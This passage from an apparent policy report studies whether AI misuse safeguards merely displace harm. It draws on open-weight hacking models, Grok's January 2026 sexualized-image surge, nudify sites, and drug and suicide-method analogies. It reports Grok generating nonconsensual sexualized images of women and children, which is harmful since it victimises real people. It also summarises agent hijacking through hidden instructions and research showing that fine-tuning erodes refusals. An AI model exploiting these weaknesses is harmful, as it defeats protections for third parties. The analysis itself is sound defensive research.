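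That is only mildly reassuring, because a single attacker could cause an epidemic even if no market existed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observed that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. For fraud, investigators could in principle estimate s from thousands of cases. Biological attacks offer almost no cases, so any estimate of s depends on judgment about who might try and what they could do. Delay also helps less here, because defenders can't protect people against a new pathogen as easily as they can patch a browser.

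### Legitimate customers who leave

Safeguards can also drive away honest customers. Hugging Face is the best-known example. Defenders who want to follow it no longer have to accept a much weaker tool. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models, Graphistry at investigating attacks and Semgrep at finding flaws. Z.ai has courted defenders directly by offering to scan open-source projects for bugs when it announced GLM-5.3, as Axios reported in August.

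CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025, and that its market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market debut in January 2026 to about $65 billion in mid-July. But revenue doesn't include people who run the models for free on their own machines, and it isn't evidence of why paying customers chose Z.ai. Some may have wanted to avoid refusals. Others probably wanted lower prices, since GLM-5.2 cost AISI about half as much per attack run as Claude Opus, or wanted to keep their data in-house.

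Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, during Fable's suspension. If American companies started using GLM that month, it would be hard to tell whether they were reacting to the suspension, to refusals, or simply to a good new model. Anthropic's retraining of its biology filter in August offers a cleaner test of the effect of refusals. If false refusals had been driving clinicians and students to other models, some should have returned after the retraining, and Anthropic could check this in its own records.

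Customers who do leave take on work that the lab used to do. An organization that runs GLM-5.2 itself has to manage access, keep logs, watch for misuse and enforce its own rules, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. The customer has chosen to take on this burden, but its own clients may know nothing about it. If the rental agency moved its assistant to an open-weight model and skipped the monitoring, its tenants would lose a layer of protection without anyone telling them.

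The agency might also be easier to attack. In agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it carries out the attacker's task. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, the software took longer to hijack GLM-5.2 than other open-weight models, but less time than it took with the American hosted ones. The agency could add a filter such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that Mistral released in August. A large company can assign staff to choose, test and maintain such a filter, but a small agency that switched to save money probably won't.

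## Sexual image abuse with mainstream and specialist tools

Sexual images of real people are a better test of displacement than hacking or biology. Someone who wants such an image can try a mainstream product with safeguards, a specialist "nudify" site that digitally undresses people in photographs, or an open-weight image model on a home computer. Researchers have quantitative data because all three have been available for years and some victims report what happened to them.

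### How image safeguards work

Most image generators start with random noise and remove it step by step until the result fits a written description, an uploaded photograph, or both. To block abuse, the company behind a hosted generator can leave sexual images out of the training data so that the model never learns to produce them. It can also use one filter to check the request and any uploaded photograph, and another to check the finished picture before the user sees it. Platforms also compare pictures with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of images that someone has already reported. This can stop a known image from spreading, but a newly generated one has no match.

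Apart from the choice of training data, none of these safeguards comes with a downloaded model, and that choice was often poor. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) explains that nudify tools typically rely on open models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux. Such models learn from huge collections of web images, and researchers have found pornography and some child abuse material in several of them.

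Filtering training data offers limited protection. The developers of Wan, an open video model, reported removing inappropriate content before training it, but *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) points out that users can restore the missing ability by fine-tuning. Hardware isn't much of an obstacle either. A popular version of Stable Diffusion needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and Wan 2.1 needs 24, so both fit on gaming cards, unlike GLM-5.2.

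Cui and colleagues also studied which tools abusers use. They collected 41 days of posts from early 2026 on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask strangers to make sexual images, and identified 24,105 AI-made images and videos. A commercial detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to Stable Diffusion models and 66.5% of the videos to Wan. The detector makes mistakes, and the people who make images for this board are probably more technical than most abusers. Still, these people differ from the criminals who kept using Gemini and ChatGPT. A small open model can make a convincing picture, so q is probably close to 1 for this kind of abuse.

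### Counting AI-made images

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, publishes the best-known counts. It identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 and 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, so the monthly rate in 2026 was about 2.8 times as high. The foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 images and videos for 2025, up 14% on the year before, and more than 3,400 of these must have been videos.

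Analysts label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes or if the victim says so, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). They used to recognize many AI images by their overly polished look, but the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this stopped working in 2025, when many looked as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs. As generators improve, analysts will probably mistake more AI images for photographs, so counts of AI images may understate their growth. The counts could also overstate it, since some creators make large sets of images of one child, and finding one set can raise the total sharply. In 2025, AI images made up only 1% of the abuse images the foundation acted on.

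Reports from children are closer to a count of victims than the number of files analysts find, because each report comes from a child who knows the image exists, which isn't true of most of those files. Under-18s in the UK can use the Report Remove service to get sexual images of themselves taken down. For the first half of 2026, the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports of images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software, and more children may have heard of the service.

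The foundation sorts AI images by severity, age and sex, but not by the tool that made them. Its figures show that the abuse has grown despite safeguards, but not how much faster it would have grown without them.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which also owned the social network X. Anyone on X could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women, and it often complied without a jailbreak. On December 31, Elon Musk, who ran both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

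Conger and colleagues took 525,000 of these images, used one AI model to find those showing women and another to classify them as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 images from an eleven-day period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample were sexualized, which scales up to about 3 million. The center's figure is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, whether or not they had consented, and some users, like Musk, were altering pictures of themselves.

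The center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone, and judging ages from pictures adds more error. The estimate is about five times the Internet Watch Foundation's count for all of 2025, but the foundation counts only images that meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse, which many of Grok's might not.

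Grok also seemed to produce far more sexualized images than the specialist tools. TechSpot reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 an hour from Grok over one day in January, while the other top websites averaged 79 an hour combined. The second figure probably understates what the specialist tools produced, because nudify sites can deliver images privately. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 sites that together averaged over 40 million visitors a month, though it included face-swap and editing tools that also have innocent uses. If one in a hundred of those visitors had made a single sexual image, the sites would have produced more than 500 an hour.

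On January 8, X limited Grok's image tools to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. In mid-January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. In samples AI Forensics collected for *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half around the new year to under 10% by January 13–14. Since the total number of images was also falling, the number of such images on X must have dropped by more than four fifths.

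Demand on X also fell, though more slowly. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found over 428,000 posts between November and the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most were posted in the two weeks around the new year. About 33,000 came in February and 15,000 in March, when Grok appeared to have stopped complying. The restrictions came too late for the women already targeted, and some of the sexualized images from December were still accessible on X in late March.

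Some of the abuse may have moved from X to Grok's own app and website, which belong to the same company. Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that both still let people generate sexual content in private. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that most of the content involved nudity or sexual activity, often more explicit than anything Grok's account had posted on X. But nobody outside xAI knows how many people used the app and website before and after the restrictions. Researchers have also had trouble studying X itself, which blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into the problem, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*.

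The nudify sites' traffic doesn't settle the question either. Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok was making about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day. If each had turned into an extra visit to one of the ten busiest nudify sites, those sites' traffic would have risen by only about 11%. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue gives a single traffic total for December through February, so a change of that size wouldn't be visible.

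The episode is an imperfect natural experiment because Grok's limits were loose well before the surge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok was removing women's clothes in public. Much of the change on December 31 was in publicity. Some of the later fall may also have happened because the fad ended or because users worried about the investigations that several governments had opened. But nudify sites were already easy to find, and there is no sign that they ever had a similar surge. A free tool inside an app that people already had open evidently attracted many who had not bothered to look for a specialist tool.

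The Grok episode suggests that the amount of harm people attempt (M) depends on the safeguards. When a popular product makes abuse easy and public, people who see the results try it themselves, so a filter that blocks the first few thousand images may also prevent many later requests.

### What happened when sites closed

MrDeepfakes, a large forum for fake sexual videos of celebrities, closed on May 5, 2025, after a service provider dropped it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for effects of the two events on three other sites. For each site, they predicted what would have happened to the deepfake section without the events,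 using a weighted average of other pornographic sections that had tracked it beforehand.

Activity rose above the prediction on all three sites. One unnamed forum had 737 more deepfake posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than predicted. The AI section of another site had 103 more posts and 11 more contributors a week than predicted, and 4chan's request board had about 3,300 more posts. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran the same test on the comparison sections and found no increase as unusual as any of these, though 4chan had only nine comparison sections.

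The increases are too large to be displacement alone. MrDeepfakes averaged about 134 posts a week over its seven years, for a total of 48,734. It may have been busier toward the end, but weekly posts on the first forum alone rose by more than five times that average. AI image and video tools were also improving, which would have increased deepfake posts without affecting the ordinary pornography in the comparison. The rise on the first forum also began in March, before either event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the law, the closure and a British enforcement deadline in March, and they didn't follow individual users between sites. Their study is good evidence that the closure failed to suppress the practice, but weaker evidence that it caused the growth elsewhere.

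Moving could also change who gets hurt. MrDeepfakes allowed only celebrities as targets, while 4chan's board has no such rule. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the board and found 86.1% asked for fake sexual images, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates. If former MrDeepfakes users began targeting people they knew, q would be above 1 for them, but they may have kept requesting images of celebrities.

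Model-sharing sites have had similar trouble. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned content depicting real people in May 2025. Cui and colleagues later collected 1,451 explicitly sexual models that 4chan users had shared, and found nearly all of them on a single archive that preserves models removed from other sites. The original hosts, mostly Civitai and Hugging Face, had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, yet all were still available. The deletions may have deterred people who didn't know about the archive, but the study might not capture that effect because it looked at a forum where users share the links.

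Traffic to nudify sites has also held up. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, despite lawsuits against several such sites and removals by platforms. Visits to the main domain of Clothoff, one of the ten, were more than double their average for the first half of the year. Since traffic to the group as a whole grew by only 4%, visitors are probably moving between sites.

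Australia has had more success. In late 2025, after a warning from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, a company withdrew three nudify services that had been getting about 100,000 Australian visits a month. In May, eSafety (2026) reported that Australian traffic to another service had risen sharply over six months, to nearly 40,000 visits in March. Even if that service had started from zero and taken all its new visitors from the three that closed, it would have replaced only about 40% of the lost visits. Other services may have gained too, and visitors using VPNs might not be counted as Australian.

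The three services later returned under a new owner, with age checks. By late June, the seven most used services had either withdrawn or taken steps to comply with the law, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*. Age checks should reduce abuse between schoolchildren, which accounts for many recent Australian cases, but they don't protect a woman whose adult coworker uploads her photograph.

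### Casual and determined abusers

These results are compatible if most people who abuse a mainstream tool are casual users and a minority are determined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 casual users each make one image a week with a popular chatbot, and 50 determined users each make ten. The company then blocks such images completely. All 50 determined users move to a specialist forum, but only 20 casual users do, and the rest stop. A study of the forum would find a surge of 520 images a week, but the total across both tools has fallen from 1,500 to 520, so s is about 0.35.

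The true proportions are unknown. X's data could help, because the company can see which accounts stopped asking after January and which began paying. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that six of Grok's twenty heaviest users had joined X in 2025, while others had older accounts. Twenty users are too few to show how typical users behaved, and heavy users are the most likely to go elsewhere.

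Casual users also don't need the skill to run an open model if someone else will do it for them. On 4chan, a small group fulfills most requests, and its most prolific member posted 780 items in the 41 days that Cui and colleagues studied. Because one determined abuser can supply many casual ones, s could be higher than we would estimate from the number of people able to run these models. Identifying a few dozen suppliers might therefore prevent more abuse than deleting another thousand models.

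## What happened when other dangerous goods were restricted

AI companies can't track what people do after being refused or banned, but researchers have better records for painkillers, household gas, burglary and online attacks. In some of these cases, almost all the blocked harm reappeared in another form, while in others most of it did not.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller designed to release the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. Crushing the original pill released the whole dose at once, which made it popular for misuse. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was hard to crush but still relieved pain. Reported misuse fell by about 40% over the next four years. Heroin deaths, which had been fairly stable for a decade, rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

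The whole country got the new pill at the same time, so researchers had no untouched group to compare. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Before 2010 the yearly misuse rate ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in places like Rhode Island. Their basic model was:

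Heroin deaths in state s and year t = α(s) + γ(t) + δ(t) × earlier misuse in s + error

α(s) accounts for lasting differences between states, and γ(t) accounts for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as cheaper heroin. δ(t) is the number of extra heroin deaths per 100,000 associated with each additional percentage point of earlier misuse, relative to 2009. It stayed close to zero until 2010 and then rose sharply. Adjusting for earlier trends as well gives an effect of about 2.5 by 2013, which implies that the new pill caused about 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island than in Illinois (0.89 × 2.5). Misuse fell by an extra 0.8 points for each point of earlier misuse, so each extra one-point fall was associated with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000.

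Any other explanation for the rise in heroin deaths has to fit the same states and years. Alpert and colleagues got similar results when they left out Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely. Earlier misuse of painkillers in general didn't predict the rise. Their best-known estimate, that the new pill caused as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013, is less certain because it depends on a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state exists.

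One study found no detectable change in total overdose deaths after OxyContin was reformulated in August 2010. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) reached a similar result in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, using monthly data that showed heroin deaths starting to climb in September 2010, one month after the switch. They also grouped states by how much oxycodone pharmacies had received and by how many people had died from heroin, which they used as a proxy for how easy heroin was to buy. After the switch, combined deaths from opioids and heroin grew more slowly in states where oxycodone was common and heroin scarce, but not in states where both were common. Nationally, they couldn't rule out that a heroin death had replaced each opioid death prevented. This doesn't prove that it did, but the contrast between states is good evidence that the benefit depended on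 how easily people could get a substitute.

Deaths from a substitute can cancel out the deaths a restriction prevents, even if most people don't switch. By Evans and colleagues' rough estimates, 0.15% of recreational painkiller users die of an opioid overdose in a year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. That makes q, the relative harm of the substitute, about 3.3, so the restriction no longer reduces deaths once s, the share who switch, reaches 30%. In one survey of OxyContin users in treatment, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had moved to heroin. That is about 23% of the total, not far below the 30% threshold, though people in treatment aren't typical users.

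The substitute then became deadlier. NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020) summarizes a later study that followed the same states until 2017. From about 2013, deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids also rose faster where OxyContin misuse had been common, and total overdose deaths ended up higher there. The reformulation may still have kept some people from starting to misuse opioids, but after seven years any such benefit had not made up for the deaths among existing users.

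Zhang and Guth (2021) argue that blaming OxyContin's reformulation for the rise in heroin deaths overlooks other oxycodone pills. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* uses newly released records of every oxycodone sale from 2006 to 2014. OxyContin made up only 3% of the pills sold between 2006 and 2012, or about 20% after adjusting for strength, and the generic versions could still be crushed. In cities with high OxyContin misuse, generics replaced roughly 68% of the lost OxyContin sales. Heroin deaths later rose where people had been exposed to generics, and OxyContin exposure stopped predicting those deaths once the model included both. Zhang and Guth conclude that the reformulation had no overall effect on opioid or heroin deaths. The sudden national break in heroin deaths in September 2010 fits this account poorly, although they note that the increase in their own data wasn't statistically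 significant until 2012.

Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, found that people switched to Opana ER, another strong slow-release opioid, before moving to heroin. By January 2012, growth in Opana ER had offset about 41% of the national decline in OxyContin. Its maker introduced a crush-resistant version the next month, and heroin deaths then rose further in states where people had moved to Opana. Graham and colleagues estimate that preventing the switch to Opana in 2010 could have reduced the growth in heroin deaths up to 2016 by as much as a third. These researchers disagree about which drug people took next, but they agree that changing one product did little good while close substitutes remained available.

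### Coal gas and paracetamol

British homes once used coal gas, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. During the 1960s and 1970s, suppliers moved to cheaper kinds of gas that contained little or none. They weren't trying to prevent suicide, so the timing of the switch didn't depend on suicide rates. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell along with the gas's carbon monoxide content among men and women of every age group.

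*British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that total suicides in England and Wales also fell, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they continued to increase in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of the 1963 total, or about 2,290 deaths, which leaves about 3,430 by other methods. By 1975 almost all suicides were by other methods, about 260 more such deaths than in 1963. Even if displacement caused that entire increase, it replaced only about 12% of the gas deaths. This assumes that suicides by other methods would otherwise have stayed level. If they would have fallen, displacement was greater, but the increases elsewhere in Europe make such a fall less likely.

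Results differed between groups. Kreitman found that suicides by other methods generally increased, and markedly in some groups. A later reanalysis by Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, found that more overdose deaths partly offset the decline among women and younger men. But some of the increase in other methods may have had different causes, such as unemployment. *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, by Kreitman and Platt, reported a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and non-gas suicides from 1955 to 1980. This is weak evidence, because two series that both rise over 25 years will often correlate strongly.

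Scotland and the Netherlands also made their gas safer, but the benefit was less obvious. Clarke and Mayhew compared them with England and Wales in *Crime as Opportunity* (1989) and concluded that a separate rise in suicides by other methods had hidden the gains. This conclusion fits their theory that opportunity helps to cause crime and suicide, and it is hard to test because nobody knows how many people would have died by other methods if the gas had stayed poisonous. The arrival of gas in British homes in the late 19th century does support it, though, because gas suicides rose quickly with no sign that suicides by other methods fell.

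So people had alternatives, but most of those protected by the safer gas evidently didn't use them. Clarke and Mayhew argue that suicide depends on a person having access, when their restraints are weak, to a method they find neither too difficult nor too repugnant. A crisis may also pass before the person finds another method.

In September 1998 the UK introduced a much smaller obstacle, a limit on how many paracetamol tablets shops could sell in one pack. Hawton and colleagues (2013) compared paracetamol deaths in England and Wales with the number expected from the earlier trend. They estimated 43% fewer deaths over the next 11 years, or about 765 lives saved. They saw little sign that people had switched to other methods, since the result barely changed when they allowed for deaths from other kinds of poisoning and for suicides overall. But there was no comparable region without the limit,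 and Morgan and colleagues had reported in 2007 that deaths from some unrestricted drugs fell over the same period. The limit probably saved lives, though perhaps fewer than 765.

### Burglars and attacks for hire

Criminologists usually look for displacement by comparing crime in different places. If a town improves the locks and lighting on one estate, they compare burglaries there with burglaries in the surrounding streets and in a similar area farther away. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 on the estate, rise from 100 to 110 in the surrounding streets, and stay at 200 in the distant area. The 10 extra burglaries in the surrounding streets are a quarter of the 40 prevented on the estate, so a quarter of the prevented crime has moved. If burglaries in the surrounding streets had fallen instead, criminologists would call it diffusion of benefits, which can happen because burglars don't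 know exactly where the new precautions end.

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures like these, which contained 574 checks for displacement or diffusion. They found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. These percentages don't measure how much crime moved, but thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the size of the effects. In those, when crime did move to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area. Most evaluations couldn't have detected a burglar who moved to another city or took up fraud, so the review probably understates displacement somewhat.

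"Booters" are websites that, for a small fee, let customers with no technical skill knock a website or a rival gamer offline by flooding the connection with traffic. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) used five years of attack measurements to estimate how many attacks would have occurred without various police actions. After the FBI seized 15 booter sites in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. If attacks returned to their earlier level after ten weeks, the operation prevented about 6% of a year's attacks (a third of ten weeks, divided by 52).

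Police in several countries tried again on a larger scale in December 2022 and May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) found that over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. The revived sites lost 80–90% of their visitors, which suggests that many customers didn't follow them to their new addresses. But attacks worldwide fell by only 20–40%, for six weeks at most, and the second wave had little effect. Customers who lost one site could easily find another. To keep attacks down, police would have had to repeat the operation every few weeks, and even that might not have kept working.

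Advertising may have worked better on casual customers. For about six months from December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search ads warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign while attacks on American ones continued to rise. This is only one comparison between two countries. The ads didn't remove any booters, so any effect must have come from changing people's minds.

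### What separates the cases

Heroin satisfied the same need as OxyContin, and dealers in many places delivered it. Where heroin was scarce, the reformulated OxyContin seems to have done some good, even though people there had been misusing oxycodone just as heavily as elsewhere. How easily users can get a close substitute therefore matters even when they are highly determined.

How determined or impulsive people are affects whether they still want a substitute by the time they can get it. If the number who still want it halves every h days, a delay of d days leaves a share of 0.5^(d/h). With a three-day delay, an eighth of people would persist if the number halves every day, but over 99% would persist if it halves every year. People with an addiction or a criminal business are close to the second case. Many people in a suicidal crisis are closer to the first, which would explain why safer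 gas saved so many of them.

The restriction also has to last. British gas never became poisonous again, so the change protected people through every later crisis, whereas the booter market recovered within weeks. The restrictions differed in coverage too, because the gas suppliers changed the product in every home and Purdue changed only its own pill.

Casual sexual image abuse, like most of the surge on Grok, is the AI misuse that most resembles the coal gas case. Refusals probably help most against people who act on a whim, because even a small inconvenience may put them off.

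Professional hackers are more like OxyContin users in states with plenty of heroin. They have a lasting motive and, since GLM-5.3, a close substitute. But the comparison overstates the harm from switching. Heroin was about three times as deadly as the pills it replaced, so the benefit disappeared even when only a minority of users switched. An open-weight model is usually a little worse than the hosted one. If q is 0.9, a tenth of the blocked harm is still prevented even if every hacker switches, and more is prevented if some fraudsters don't switch.

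Account bans, like booter seizures, interrupt abusers briefly. After Anthropic's ban, Alibaba quickly moved to a new pool of accounts, which looks much like a booter returning under a new address. The revived booters lost visitors, which suggests that bans could still do lasting damage to resellers of AI access, who need customers to find them again. A ban does less damage to an abuser who works alone and so has no customers to lose.

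It is hard to say which of these cases biological misuse most resembles. Anyone who plans an attack for months is determined, so a refusal won't delay them long enough for the motive to fade. Safeguards work against such a person only while the alternatives are poor, as they were in the states with little heroin. SaferAI's biology results for GLM-5.2 suggest that the alternatives may not stay poor for long.

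### Where the comparison fails

Dealers had to smuggle and deliver every dose of heroin, so it could be scarce in one state and common in another. Evans and colleagues could therefore find places without a good substitute. Anyone can download an open-weight model at almost no cost, wherever they live, so the only comparable group is people who lack the skill or equipment to use one.

Switching can also be much faster, because someone refused by one chatbot can paste the same request into another within a minute. Even if half of the people who wanted to misuse a chatbot lost interest every hour, 99% would still want to after a minute. The Grok episode suggests that small inconveniences deter more people than we would expect from this calculation, but a refusal can't delay people nearly as long as safer gas did unless the other popular chatbots also refuse. If only one lab acts, people can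 switch to another chatbot, just as they could switch from Purdue's reformulated pills to crushable generics.

The outcomes also differ. Overdoses and suicides mainly kill the person whose access was restricted, while a single AI user can defraud hundreds of people. A safeguard could therefore deter nearly all casual abusers and still prevent little harm if a few prolific ones switch to other tools. Studies that count the people deterred would then overstate the reduction in harm.

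Finally, open-weight models improve every few months, whereas other suicide methods didn't become easier at that pace after Britain changed its gas. Fentanyl is the nearest parallel in these cases, since it changed the result of the OxyContin switch about three years after researchers could first have measured that result. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag frontier models by four to seven months in hacking skills, so a careful study of where blocked hackers went could be out of date by the time it was published.

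## Fine-tuners and deployers who build on a lab's model

Most businesses that build on a frontier model have no interest in misusing it, but they can weaken the lab's safeguards without noticing. They can also add protections that the lab cannot provide.

### What a deployer inherits and what it must add

The rental agency inherits the lab's refusal training and, if the model is hosted, its filters and monitoring. None of these enforce rules specific to the agency's business, such as who may write to which tenant, so the agency has to enforce those rules itself.

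The agency can begin by sending written instructions with every request, such as to write only letters about tenancies. Users can sometimes get a model to ignore its instructions, so limits on access are more reliable. If the agency's software sends letters only to tenants of the landlord who is logged in, a jailbreak won't get a letter to anyone else. A rule in ordinary code can also hold back any letter with bank details that differ from those on file. The agency should test these safeguards with fake fraud attempts before launch, and again whenever the lab or the software firm changes the model.

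People can then review only the held letters. Say landlords send 2,000 letters a week and 1% contain new bank details. Reading every letter for two minutes would take about 67 hours, while phoning the landlords who sent the held letters would take 20 calls.

Some rules, such as a ban on threatening language, are too vague for ordinary code to enforce. Businesses used to have to train a filter for these rules and retrain it whenever the rules changed. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI released two free filters that apply whatever written policy they are given. This helps small companies that couldn't train their own. But because anyone can download the filters, attackers can study them for weaknesses. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the release was still useful against less determined abusers, since determined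 ones would get through anyway.

### What only the deployer knows and what only the lab knows

In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone a link to a malicious website. The email may contain only the link and a warning about a deadline. The harmful part is the website, which isn't in the model's input, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve the email scanners and lists of dangerous links that protect people whether a human or a model wrote the message.

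The rent letter fits this argument well because the agency has the landlord's phone number and the model doesn't. Biology also fits, up to a point. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a model guaranteed never to help bioterrorists would have to refuse all bioengineering requests, and Anthropic came close to this by blocking almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5.

But a model that can't judge every request correctly can still be worth restricting. The two authors accept this for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the context. They also think it reasonable for a model to refuse all nude images, even though it can't tell whether the person shown has consented, because this hinders legitimate users far less than refusing to write any emails would. In the earlier accounting, the choice depends on how b compares with D. *AI safety is sometimes a model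 property*, a reply to the essay, argues more generally that some measures work best in the model and others in the product around it.

Labs also have information that deployers lack. A lab knows its model's training data and test results, and if it hosts the model, it can compare requests from different customers. If the fraudster spread forty letters across forty rental agencies, each agency would see only one change of bank details, but the lab could connect the letters. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this kind of monitoring is an advantage of hosted models and is much easier than building safety into the model.

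Engineers in other industries have long dealt with this division of knowledge. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts safety work on frontier models with traditional safety engineering. Frontier model researchers test, for example, whether a model will explain how to make a bomb, regardless of where it is used, while traditional safety engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that setting includes the road layout and the weather.

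Passing a safety assessment in one setting is poor evidence of safety in another. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing defended a new 737 MAX subsystem by pointing to its good record in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner, Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A software firm takes a similar risk if it relies on the lab's test results after retraining the model or connecting it to a payment system.

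Kroll and colleagues also object that labs' focus on better models and filters leaves responsibility for safety with front-line developers and consumers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend downstream defenses but acknowledge that these impose a great cost on the rest of society. They argue that model developers should bear some of that cost because they profit from the beneficial uses.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

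Some people fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, but a firm can also remove them by accident while fine-tuning for other purposes. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training on common, harmless datasets could make a model more likely to answer harmful requests, though less so than training on harmful data.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes researchers' several explanations. One is that refusal training mainly affects the first few word fragments of an answer. Training on the property-software firm's obliging letters would then make a compliant opening more likely, even for requests the model used to refuse. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the problem as a kind of forgetting, in which learning a new task overwrites part of what the model learned before. In its experiments, two 7-billion-parameter models became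 easier to attack after training on school mathematics, labeling the sentiment of short texts, or code.

Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can weaken a model's refusal training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) started with models that had refused every request in a harmful set and trained them on 100 harmless examples. Choosing the examples that conflicted least with the earlier refusal training did less damage than choosing at random, but the models still complied with more than half of the harmful requests.

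*NeST* (2026) found a smaller effect in ten models that developers had adapted for particular fields, languages or kinds of reasoning. Jailbreaks worked 53.8% of the time on these models and 44.5% of the time on the originals. Because the originals were already easy to jailbreak, fine-tuning accounted for only about a sixth of the successful jailbreaks on the adapted models.

Medical versions of the same model can differ widely in safety. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a medical version called UltraMedical on high-risk medical questions. On the paper's measure of unsafe responses, the original scored 1.6 and UltraMedical scored 61.2, but a different medical version of the same model scored only 4.8.

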